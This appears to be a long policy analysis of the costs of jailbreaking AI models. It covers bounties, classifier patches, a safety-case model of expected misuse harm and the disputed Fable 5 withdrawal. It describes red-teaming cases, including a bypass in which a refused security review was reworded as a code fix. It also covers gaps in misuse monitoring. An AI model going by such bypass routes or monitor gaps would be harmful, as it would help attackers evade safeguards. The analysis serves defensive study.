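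The same post describes a recent repair, a new classifier that Anthropic had within about two and a half weeks of a US government order prompted by a jailbreak report. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In the 2025 experiment, false positives also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of advanced biology questions.

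This kind of damage can take much longer to undo than to cause. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier, consulting experts and retraining it so that it would block less legitimate work. A company that patches in a hurry may therefore shift much of the burden to honest users for a while.

### Buying jailbreaks first

A company can only patch a jailbreak it knows about. Its own monitoring may reveal one, but may miss a jailbreak that gets past every filter. Bug bounties reward people for reporting weaknesses, which gives someone who finds a jailbreak a reason to tell the company instead of selling it.

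Anthropic's 2025 program paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality and how widely it worked. Anthropic calculated that the top reward comes to $520 an hour if a skilled person needs 50 hours, but this assumes that the person is certain to succeed. With a one-in-ten chance of winning after 50 hours, the expected pay is $52 an hour, little more than the wage in the example above.

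The public challenge shows how much searching a company can get for its money. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model, and that four teams shared $55,000. The participants spent roughly 3,700 hours in total, so the payout was about $15 an hour. Many presumably took part out of curiosity or for the reputation, and a company can't count on those motives to keep experts looking year after year.

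Rewards have since gone up. Cunningham and colleagues offered as much as $35,000 in later tests and paid extra for more detailed answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000, but only to the first person to get answers to all five test questions with a single jailbreak. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the program permanent. These sums are well below the $172,000 that OpenAI now offers for exceptional critical findings in its general bug bounty (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

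Companies don't have to run these programs alone. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak leading companies' models.

A seller who can find 1,000 buyers at $25 makes $25,000, as much as OpenAI's old reward. If the reward doubles, the seller needs 2,000 buyers to match it, and each extra buyer is another person who might report the jailbreak. Anthropic similarly argues in its 2025 report that a jailbreak stays useful on the black market only if the seller finds buyers who won't hand it in for the bounty. A large reward therefore makes wide sharing riskier even if the original finder never considers claiming it.

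This works best when any buyer can claim the money. OpenAI's biology program and Anthropic's program for weapons-related jailbreaks accept only approved applicants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic (2025) did agree to take reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media or other public sites, which helps with those already circulating.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the agreements are much too broad. Anthropic's forbids participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks outside the program without permission. It is also unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness. If they may not, the jailbreak still works on the second company's model after the first has paid to fix its own.

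Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement. Submitters can also tell other affected companies, and they can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. But the program pays nothing, so it does little to compete with criminal buyers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected company and pay rewards from a common fund.

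Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programs they run, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A company that ignores free reports has more to gain from reading them than from offering a bounty.

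### Where the next unit of effort should go

The case for robust filters starts from the attacker's cheapest option, which in the example is the skilled person, who spends about 5% of the budget on accounts. Doubling the price of an account adds $100, while a filter that doubles the hours adds $2,000. To match the whole effect of the better filter in the table, a company would have to raise the price of an account from $5 to about $115. A filter also works against stolen accounts, jailbreaks from other systems and attackers who need only one answer. The newest filters cost far less to run than the first ones.

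However, robust filters have so far delayed jailbreaks without making them impossible. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty program still found universal jailbreaks for the third system in their comparison, using substantial effort and automated tools. Once such a jailbreak spreads, the money the company spent on making jailbreaks hard to find protects it very little until it patches the flaw.

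Enforcement affects every user of a shared jailbreak, even a jailbreak the company doesn't know about, as long as something in the exchanges or the account's history still looks suspicious. It can also quickly improve the defenses of a company with weak sign-up checks. Raising the price of an account from 10 cents to $5 multiplies the cost of the automated search by 34 without changing the model. The dollar figures understate the effect of strict identity checks, because the skilled attacker would have to find about 20 other people's IDs instead of paying $100.

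If a few hundred dollars' worth of fixed prompts can break a company's model, the company should probably work on filters next. Other companies have already published and deployed the methods, and bans can't do much when attackers need so few queries. A company that already has strong filters seems likely to gain more from enforcement, starting with counting flags across linked accounts. Its filters already produce the flags, and whenever the company doesn't act on one, the attacker can try again without penalty.

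## From attacker effort to expected harm

The budgets above show how much effort an attack takes. A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much harm to expect at that level of effort, since needing 40 hours of work might deter nearly everyone or hardly anyone. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to estimate this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, an imaginary company argues that its AI assistant, with safeguards, doesn't raise expected harm above a threshold the company has set. AISI, whose staff co-wrote the paper, presents it as one possible approach and expects developers to adapt it.

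### The attacker and the three curves

The attacker is a novice, meaning someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An "attempt" is when a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way, so asking a chatbot a few alarming questions one evening doesn't count.

The estimate depends on three curves:

| Curve | What it describes | Where the company gets it |
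|---|---|---|
| Time-cost curve | The chance that an attempt succeeds, given the time a novice puts in | Experts' judgment and tests of what the model can do |
| Willingness to pay | How long novices keep going before they give up | Experts' judgment |
| Safeguard evasion cost | The number of harmful requests answered, given the time spent getting past safeguards | Red-teaming |

The company needs one time-cost curve for novices without an AI assistant and another for novices with an unprotected assistant that answers everything. It then uses the red-team results to work out a third curve for novices with the assistant it plans to release.

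### Counting the red team's time

Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the path to harm and keep it from the people who build the safeguards. Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered, in any order and with any wording. They may use anything a novice could get, including jailbreaks for sale. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. This gives the company a curve for each red-teamer.

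Real bans would keep interrupting the red-teamers and make the results noisier. The company therefore leaves their accounts open, tells them whenever they would have been banned, and adds time to their score for each ban. To set that time, a separate team measures how long it takes to regain access despite the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try. If a red-teamer spends 20 hours on jailbreaks and would have lost four accounts, and each takes 15 hours to replace, the recorded time is 80 hours. The 60 added hours play the same role as the (F ÷ B) × A term in the earlier budget, but in hours instead of dollars. The company has to repeat the separate team's test only when it changes its identity checks.

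Patching needs a similar correction. The imaginary company updates its safeguards every 24 hours, and its experts think a novice can't use more than three answers a day. A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could get through all the requests before the first update. So during the test, the company also updates the safeguards after every three answered requests.

The contractors on the red team get a flat wage and a bonus for raising the estimated risk. They can't own shares in the company, because a shareholder might gain more from a successful launch than from finding a weakness. The company also drops contractors who do much worse than the others.

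### Turning time into risk

The annual risk is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) the probability density of novices giving up after t days. The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts. Uplift is then a subtraction:

uplift = risk with the protected assistant − risk with no assistant

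The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant misprints p_none, the curve for novices without an assistant, as p_pre, the curve for the unprotected assistant. As printed, the formula implies that the assistant reduces risk whenever its safeguards delay attackers at all.

The red-team results come in through one more equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_post is the curve for the protected assistant, r is the number of requests answered so far, Q is the number a novice would make per day with the unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the total time lost to safeguards over those r requests. At two requests a day, 60 requests take 30 days. If safeguards add 60 days, the chance of success on day 90 is what it would have been on day 30 with the unprotected assistant. In this model, safeguards only delay attackers, so anyone patient enough eventually has the same chance of success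 as without safeguards.

### A 30-day example

Suppose a project takes exactly 30 days of work with the unprotected assistant and 120 days without an assistant. Novices give up at a steady rate and last 30 days on average, so the share still working after t days is e^(−t/30).

| Situation | Days needed | Successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 1.8 |
| Unprotected assistant | 30 | 36.8 |
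| Safeguards that add 60 days | 90 | 5.0 |
| Reusable jailbreak, found in 10 days | 40 | 26.4 |
| Reusable jailbreak, obtained free | 30 | 36.8 |

Safeguards that add 60 days to an attack cut successes about sevenfold. They cut successes by only 28% if the attacker can find a reusable jailbreak in 10 days, and not at all if someone else provides one for free.

The effect on uplift is larger, because some of these novices would have succeeded anyway. The unprotected assistant adds 35 successes per 100 attempts and the protected one adds about 3, an elevenfold difference. Once safeguards delay an attacker by more than the 90 days the assistant saves, a sensible attacker stops using it, and further delay has no effect. The equations don't include this limit. With a delay of 120 days, they give 0.7 successes per 100 attempts, which is fewer than with no assistant. A company that applied them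 without correcting for this would overestimate the benefit of its safeguards.

The result also depends heavily on how long people persist. If novices persist for 90 days on average instead of 30, the same 60-day delay cuts successes by only about half. I doubt any expert could say with confidence which average is closer to the truth, since few people have made such attempts and most who gave up presumably never told anyone.

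Differences between attackers also matter. If safeguards delay half of them by 10 days and the other half by 110, the average delay is still 60 days, but about 14 attempts in 100 succeed instead of 5. This is a good reason to keep a separate curve for each red-teamer until the last step, as Clymer and colleagues do.

Published red-teaming times imply much smaller cuts than sevenfold. AISI's testers needed 7 hours for the harder of the two models compared earlier. That is less than one working day, and it cuts successes by about 3% in the 30-day example. A pace based on Anthropic's 2025 challenge would be 50 hours for the first eight questions and three hours for each one after that. At that pace, 40 questions would take about 146 hours, or 18 working days, which cuts successes by 46%.

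Novices would be slower than AISI's testers, perhaps by a lot. If they took ten times as long, the 3% would become 25%. The safety case deliberately overstates the risk by using red-teamers who are better than the average novice. Clymer and colleagues accept that overly cautious estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

### When a universal jailbreak appears

Red-teaming before launch can't show that risk will stay below the threshold, because far more people look for jailbreaks after launch and may share what they find. The imaginary company therefore keeps its red team working throughout the deployment. It promises that if an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, it will improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month.

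To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure. Novices start attempts at random times until, on a chosen day, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards worthless. Anyone partway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues at the pace the unprotected assistant allows. Averaged over many runs, risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared, so the company has about two months to notice the jailbreak and one month to respond.

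The inputs to this simulation are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues call one month arbitrary. They also say that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days.

It would be too slow in the 30-day example too. Suppose 100 attempts start each year at a steady rate, and the safeguards slow every part of the work equally. Someone who is 60 days into an attempt has done 20 days' worth of work, and needs only 10 more days once a free jailbreak appears. In the 30 days after the jailbreak's release, about 3.9 attempts succeed, compared with 0.4 in an ordinary 30 days. The rate later settles at about 3.0 per 30 days. It is highest in the first month because everyone already working on an attempt speeds up at once.

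The company also has to find out about the jailbreak. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic wrote that it knew of no public universal jailbreak of its upgraded biology and chemistry classifiers since May 2025. Its outside investigators hadn't found any in private spaces either, though Anthropic acknowledged that they might have failed to get into the right ones. The jailbreaks that its bounty program and outside testers found took longer to fix than it had hoped.

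### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues write that some of their assumptions are false, but that a company can make all of them conservative by choosing inputs that overstate the risk. This works better for some assumptions than for others.

**The safety case counts only the attacker's time.** The ban test converts lost accounts into hours, which seems reasonable when the attacker can replace them. An arrest can't be converted this way because it ends the attempt. The safety case includes reports to the police but doesn't model their effect, so it probably overstates the risk from people who fear prison.

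However, measuring effort in human time may understate the risk. According to an October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company compared an automated red-teaming system with people in its bug bounties for biological weapons. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. If a similar system reduced the delay in the 30-day example from 60 days to two, safeguards would cut successes by about 6% instead of 86%. Attackers may not have a system that good, and sending many queries would probably lose them a lot of accounts. But a company that measures E(r) only with people working by hand could get it badly wrong.

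**The safety case assumes the number of attempts is fixed.** A capable assistant might encourage more people to try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) allows for this by splitting uplift into three parts: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to target more valuable or better defended victims. The safety case covers only the first, since it uses the same a and D with and without the assistant.

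Choosing a pessimistic number of attempts doesn't fully solve the problem, because a company needs separate estimates of a with and without the assistant. If the assistant raises attempts from 100 to 200 a year, the 60-day safeguards allow 10.0 successes, compared with 1.8 without the assistant, so the uplift is about 8.1. A company that used 200 in both cases would get 6.3, because its estimate for the case without the assistant would include attempts that nobody would make in that case.

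The estimate assumes that attempts are independent. Connections between attempts don't by themselves change the average, because expected successes add up the same way with or without them. But a shared jailbreak lowers the delay for many people at once. If one attempt in ten has a free jailbreak from start to finish, successes per 100 attempts rise from 5.0 to 8.2, and that tenth accounts for almost half of them. Successes may also come close together, which could overwhelm an emergency response even if the annual average looks tolerable. Clymer and colleagues address this with continuous red-teaming, in which testers look for shared jailbreaks and buy them where they can.

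The model assumes that attackers ask the protected assistant the same questions, in the same order, as they would ask an unprotected one. An attacker who keeps running into safeguards will more likely ask only the few questions that matter most. If the 60-day delay comes from 60 requests that each take an extra day, an attacker who needs only five answers is delayed by five days, and the reduction in successes shrinks from 86% to 15%.

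Clymer and colleagues agree that their argument is hard to justify when a few requests can lead to serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats to future research. Anthropic's February report has the same weak point. The company keeps its earlier assumption of dozens of queries, but acknowledges that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. It expects sustained help to be far more useful, and says it is less confident in its safeguards if that is wrong. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that sustained help is probably more dangerous, but argues that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems that a single conversation could solve. That seems plausible to me for someone who already has most of the skills, but less so for the novice in this safety case.

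### How developers have estimated the risk

Anthropic declined to make this kind of calculation in its ASL-3 report, published in the same month as the safety case. It wrote that nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophic harm from AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Instead, it set a qualitative standard of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic again assessed the risk qualitatively, describing its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

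Anthropic gave people two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on the graders' scale, and those who had only the internet scored 25%. Every plan still contained critical failures. The trial measured the quality of a plan after two days, so we can't use it to estimate an attacker's chance of success after weeks or months. Anthropic itself finds it hard to tell from such scores how much a model would help a real attacker.

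The results of trials like this also depend on how researchers set them up. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists participants, trial length and tasks among the factors that can affect them, and warns that people often rely on trials without knowing where the trials' assumptions stop applying.

By August 2026, Anthropic had given numerical estimates for a different threat, that of well-resourced groups developing new biological or chemical weapons. As thezvi reports, the company put the chance that a given group makes an attempt at 1–10%, the chance that the attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon at 5–20%. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per group. The overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups.

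The high end of that range is 400 times the low end, so the estimate is of little use for deciding whether a particular safeguard is good enough. It also has no term for the time that safeguards add to an attacker's work. Still, publishing the separate factors was useful because it let thezvi object to specific ones. He thinks the estimate puts the chance of use far too low, especially for accidental release, and that a large state would be much more likely to make an attempt if it expected to succeed.

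A company that builds a safety case chooses the experts, many of the inputs and sometimes the threshold, and it usually wants to release its AI model. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the concern that asking people to argue for safety encourages motivated reasoning. Clymer, quoted there, expects safety cases to be valuable mostly because they make researchers think more clearly. I find that convincing for the expected-harm model in this section. Its final number could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but working through it shows that a free jailbreak can cancel 60 days of delay, which is hard to see from an attack success rate.

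The safety case must also include evidence that the safeguards will stay on. Its evidence is that the company has promised to keep them in place and that nobody outside seems both willing and able to remove them. This leaves out the possibility that the company might switch them off by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers failed to run on contractor traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. According to thezvi, about 50,000 people had this access, and Anthropic's main worry was that similar mistakes might exist elsewhere.

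A company could include such mistakes in its estimate. In the 30-day example, if 5% of attackers had a route with no working safeguards, successes per 100 attempts would rise by about a third, from 5.0 to 6.6. Red-teaming the protected route would not reveal this increase.

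## Whether "expensive to break" is an acceptable standard: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A company that estimates expected harm assumes that some attackers will get through and has to decide how many it can accept. Anthropic took a similar position when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to keep any others narrow, meaning they unlock only some specific behavior. It combined this with monitoring meant to detect successful attacks quickly and shut them down.

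Under the rival standard, any credible jailbreak that unlocks a dangerous capability is a failure, and the company must fix it or withdraw the model. US officials took roughly this position three days after the release, and Fable 5 went offline worldwide.

### From release to return

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government hadn't objected.

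That source spoke to Axios, whose *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the next few days. On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which Amazon researchers had jailbroken the new model. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down and did not explain the threat.

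The formal order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It was an export control that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A company that already knew its users' nationalities might have kept the models available to its American customers.

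The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the new classifier described earlier, which targets the behavior in the Amazon report. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also committed to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The company describes these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" is a strong word for a product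 that needed no license in early June, but it fits an official's statement to Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with clear technical criteria.

### What the Amazon report showed

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the government's side the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had refused to fix it or pull the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order, and accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness".

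Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known. It later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find them too. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5.

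Anthropic sent the report to Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped pioneer bug bounties. She describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the fixes. Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need this kind of help every day.

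More than a hundred security experts called on the government to rescind the order, according to Techzine. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues who signed the open letter hadn't read the report, so their support is better evidence of the value of such models to defenders than of what Amazon found.

One of several points still in dispute is whether the technique was a jailbreak. thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, agrees with Moussouris that the system was working as intended. But Moussouris also told a reporter that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, and Anthropic's post of June 30 calls the technique a bypass. Fable 5 refused one request and then gave much of the same information in response to another, so "bypass" seems a fair word, though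 that doesn't make the information dangerous.

A more important question is whether the technique could have unlocked abilities that only Mythos-class models have. Amazon's researchers tested it on known and planted flaws. Their results are good evidence that a safeguard failed, but weak evidence on whether the technique would uncover flaws that other models miss, unless some of the planted ones were very hard to find. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models has the same limitation because it covers only the flaws in the report. Settling the question would require trying the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other models can't.

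The exploit code is also awkward for Anthropic. The company calls the technique's output routine defensive work, but under its published rules for Fable 5, the classifiers should block exploit development. Both descriptions may be right, because a script that confirms a patch works can also show how to attack an unpatched system.

The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* relays an unconfirmed Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence they had. If they were right, their hurry is easier to understand, but the public evidence is too weak to rely on heavily.

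### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes, and the total determines its level.

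| Axis | What raises the score | Place in the attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes the attacker further beyond existing tools | What the attacker gets for the money |
| Breadth | One technique works on more targets or tasks | Spreads the cost of the search over more uses |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone who knows the technique needs less effort and prompting skill to turn it into an attack | Queries and skilled time in the use phase |
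| Discoverability | The technique is easier to obtain | Cost of the search phase |

Only the last two axes measure attacker costs directly, and higher costs lower the score. The scale has no axis for replacement accounts or the risk of being caught, even though monitoring is part of the standard Anthropic set for itself. A jailbreak that gets its user banned on the second query could therefore receive the same score as one that goes undetected.

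Reviewers can raise a level if the total seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic's examples include a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a sample database attack taken from common tutorials, rated CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy it is. This rule would probably decide the rating of Amazon's technique. Kahn (2026) reports that Moussouris found the technique easy, so Anthropic has to defend Fable 5 by arguing that the technique was narrow and gave attackers nothing new, rather than that it was difficult.

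Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have had a high capability gain. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it, so the jailbreak is less severe even though the model does the same thing.

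This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but a falling score doesn't mean attacks have become less dangerous. Suppose ten companies sell models that can all find the same serious flaw. Each can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its model adds nothing, although together they have made the flaw easy to find. A rating also needs a date, since a jailbreak that was severe in June might score zero by December.

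### The CNAS criteria and a later proposal

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed its own criteria while Fable 5 was still offline. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommends four axes:

| CNAS axis | What it covers | Closest Anthropic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in a domain, or several domains | Breadth |
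| Depth | Whether it works for one exchange, a conversation, or a long task by an agent | None |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the content is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce it | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

It is also useful to consider a jailbreak's depth, meaning how long it keeps working. An attacker whose jailbreak fails after one answer may have to search for another before the next, whereas a jailbreak that lasts through an agent's whole task could let the attacker complete an attack with a single instruction.

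CNAS is more concerned with who makes the judgment than with turning its axes into a score, which it doesn't do. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack and try it on models from across the industry. The government would then choose a response to match the risk, from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access. In the Fable 5 case, this would have meant comparing other models before issuing an order instead of afterwards.

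A good reason not to leave the scoring to developers is that a company scoring jailbreaks of its own models has an obvious incentive to find that other models can do what the jailbroken one did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that AI companies listen to outside testers but contest the severity of their findings, set their own timelines for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed the industry rating mentioned earlier, which Ferreira likens to CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws. The rating has criteria close to each of Anthropic's axes except discoverability, so the basic approach has spread beyond one company's draft, though only as a proposal.

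### Premise one: nobody can offer perfect resistance

The argument for accepting "expensive to break" as a standard starts from the claim that no developer can prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic says it suspects that no provider can do so today. CNAS gives a more general reason, which is that a model learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples, and no model generalizes perfectly from them. Consistent with this, Davies reported that AISI had broken every system it tried.

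But it doesn't follow that a company should release a model anyway. It could keep the model private or give it only to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Given the premise, a rule against all jailbreaks amounts to a ban on public release, but such a ban might still be right.

Anthropic argued that such a rule, applied across the industry, would essentially halt all new releases. An official, however, told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models a national security threat, because they fell below the bar that Mythos had set. By that standard, the rule would have stopped only the most capable models at the time, but it would cover more models as other developers caught up.

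The right standard probably depends on how much harm a single jailbreak can do. A ban on public release may be justified if one jailbreak could help someone kill thousands of people, but it clearly isn't if the jailbreak only helps someone find software flaws that several other models can also find.

### Premise two: developers can raise the cost

Prices as far apart as those in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggest that developers have considerable control over what a jailbreak costs.

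Anthropic doesn't say in its statement how expensive "very expensive" is. Without a figure in dollars or expert hours, outsiders can't check whether the company has met its own standard. CNAS reports, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic nevertheless said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal. But a few days of expert work isn't obviously "very expensive".

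Making a model harder for attackers to use also makes it harder for legitimate users, and in cybersecurity the two groups often ask for the same thing. Suppose a model receives 10 million coding requests a day, 1,000 of them from attackers. A stricter classifier that blocks 99% of the attackers' requests instead of 90% stops 90 more of them. If it also blocks 2% of harmless requests instead of 1%, it stops about 100,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 1,100 for each additional attacker request. The stricter classifier could still be worthwhile if those 90 requests would have led to serious attacks.

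The trade looks especially poor for Amazon's technique. The new classifier sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws and produce the same exploit code, according to Anthropic's own tests. An attacker loses very little, while a developer whose routine debugging triggers the classifier gets help from a weaker model. The new classifier is worthwhile only if the technique would also have worked on flaws that Opus 4.8 cannot find or exploit, which Amazon's test did not determine.

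Moussouris predicted this outcome before the controls were lifted. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she adds that most organizations that need AI's help will never qualify for Mythos 5, and that other US developers now feel pressure to block too much to avoid export controls of their own. She also argues that the controls did nothing to slow attackers, who used other models. This argument is persuasive for anything those models can do, but it doesn't apply to abilities that only Mythos-class models have.

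According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new versions for the government and agreed that the safeguards on both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the version the government accepted on June 30 differed from the June 12 version mainly in having a filter for one contested technique.

### Premise three: monitoring catches what remains

The last premise matters most for narrow jailbreaks like Amazon's, which are too easy to find for attacker effort to protect anyone. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for that premise. After each response, Anthropic gives the model a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. The model reports whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute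 because the model has already processed the conversation.

On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they exclude any misuse it missed. If it caught 80% of real misuse, for example, both methods would flag only about 62% of that misuse. A jailbreak that misleads the model about a request might also mislead it about whether the conversation was safe.

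Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified. That is a good result for the method, but it also means Anthropic's earlier monitoring was missing large-scale misuse. The assessment also happens after the model responds, so it can't block a harmful answer.

Monitoring also reduces legitimate users' privacy somewhat. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compromise with business customers over data retention entered public beta in November. The compromise leaves conversations in the customer's own cloud. This should work well when an outsider is abusing the account, because the customer also wants to catch them, but it seems less reassuring when the customer is the attacker.

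## Which adversaries these costs deter

Whether a high price or a likely ban protects anyone depends on who the attacker is and what else that person could do. Following Becker's approach to crime, an attack is worthwhile to someone when

(chance of success × value) − costs − (chance of capture × penalty) > best alternative

The value of an attack may be money, influence or something only the attacker wants. The attacker's best alternative may be honest work, giving up, or the same attack with a different model.

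Suppose a scammer has a 40% chance of making $20,000 with a well-guarded model, for an expected return of $8,000. Queries and accounts cost $3,000. The scammer thinks there is a 1% chance of arrest and would pay $100,000 to avoid the punishment, so the risk counts as another $1,000. The scam is then worth $8,000 − $3,000 − $1,000 = $4,000. Honest work would bring in $2,000 in the same time, so the scammer goes ahead. If the company that runs the model raises the cost of queries and accounts above $5,000, honest work pays better.

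Suppose the scammer can also use a rival model that is slightly less capable and much less well guarded. With a 35% chance of success and costs of only $500, the scam is worth $5,500 there, so the scammer would already choose the rival over the well-guarded model. Raising the scammer's costs on the first company's model, even to $50,000, would therefore protect no victims. Honest work becomes the better choice only if costs at the rival rise above $4,000.

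Deterred attackers could still attack the model but no longer want to. A ban stops people who still want to attack, but only until they regain access. Displacement moves the attack to another model, where it may work almost as well. A company can't easily use its own logs to tell which of these happened, because the harmful queries stop in all three cases.

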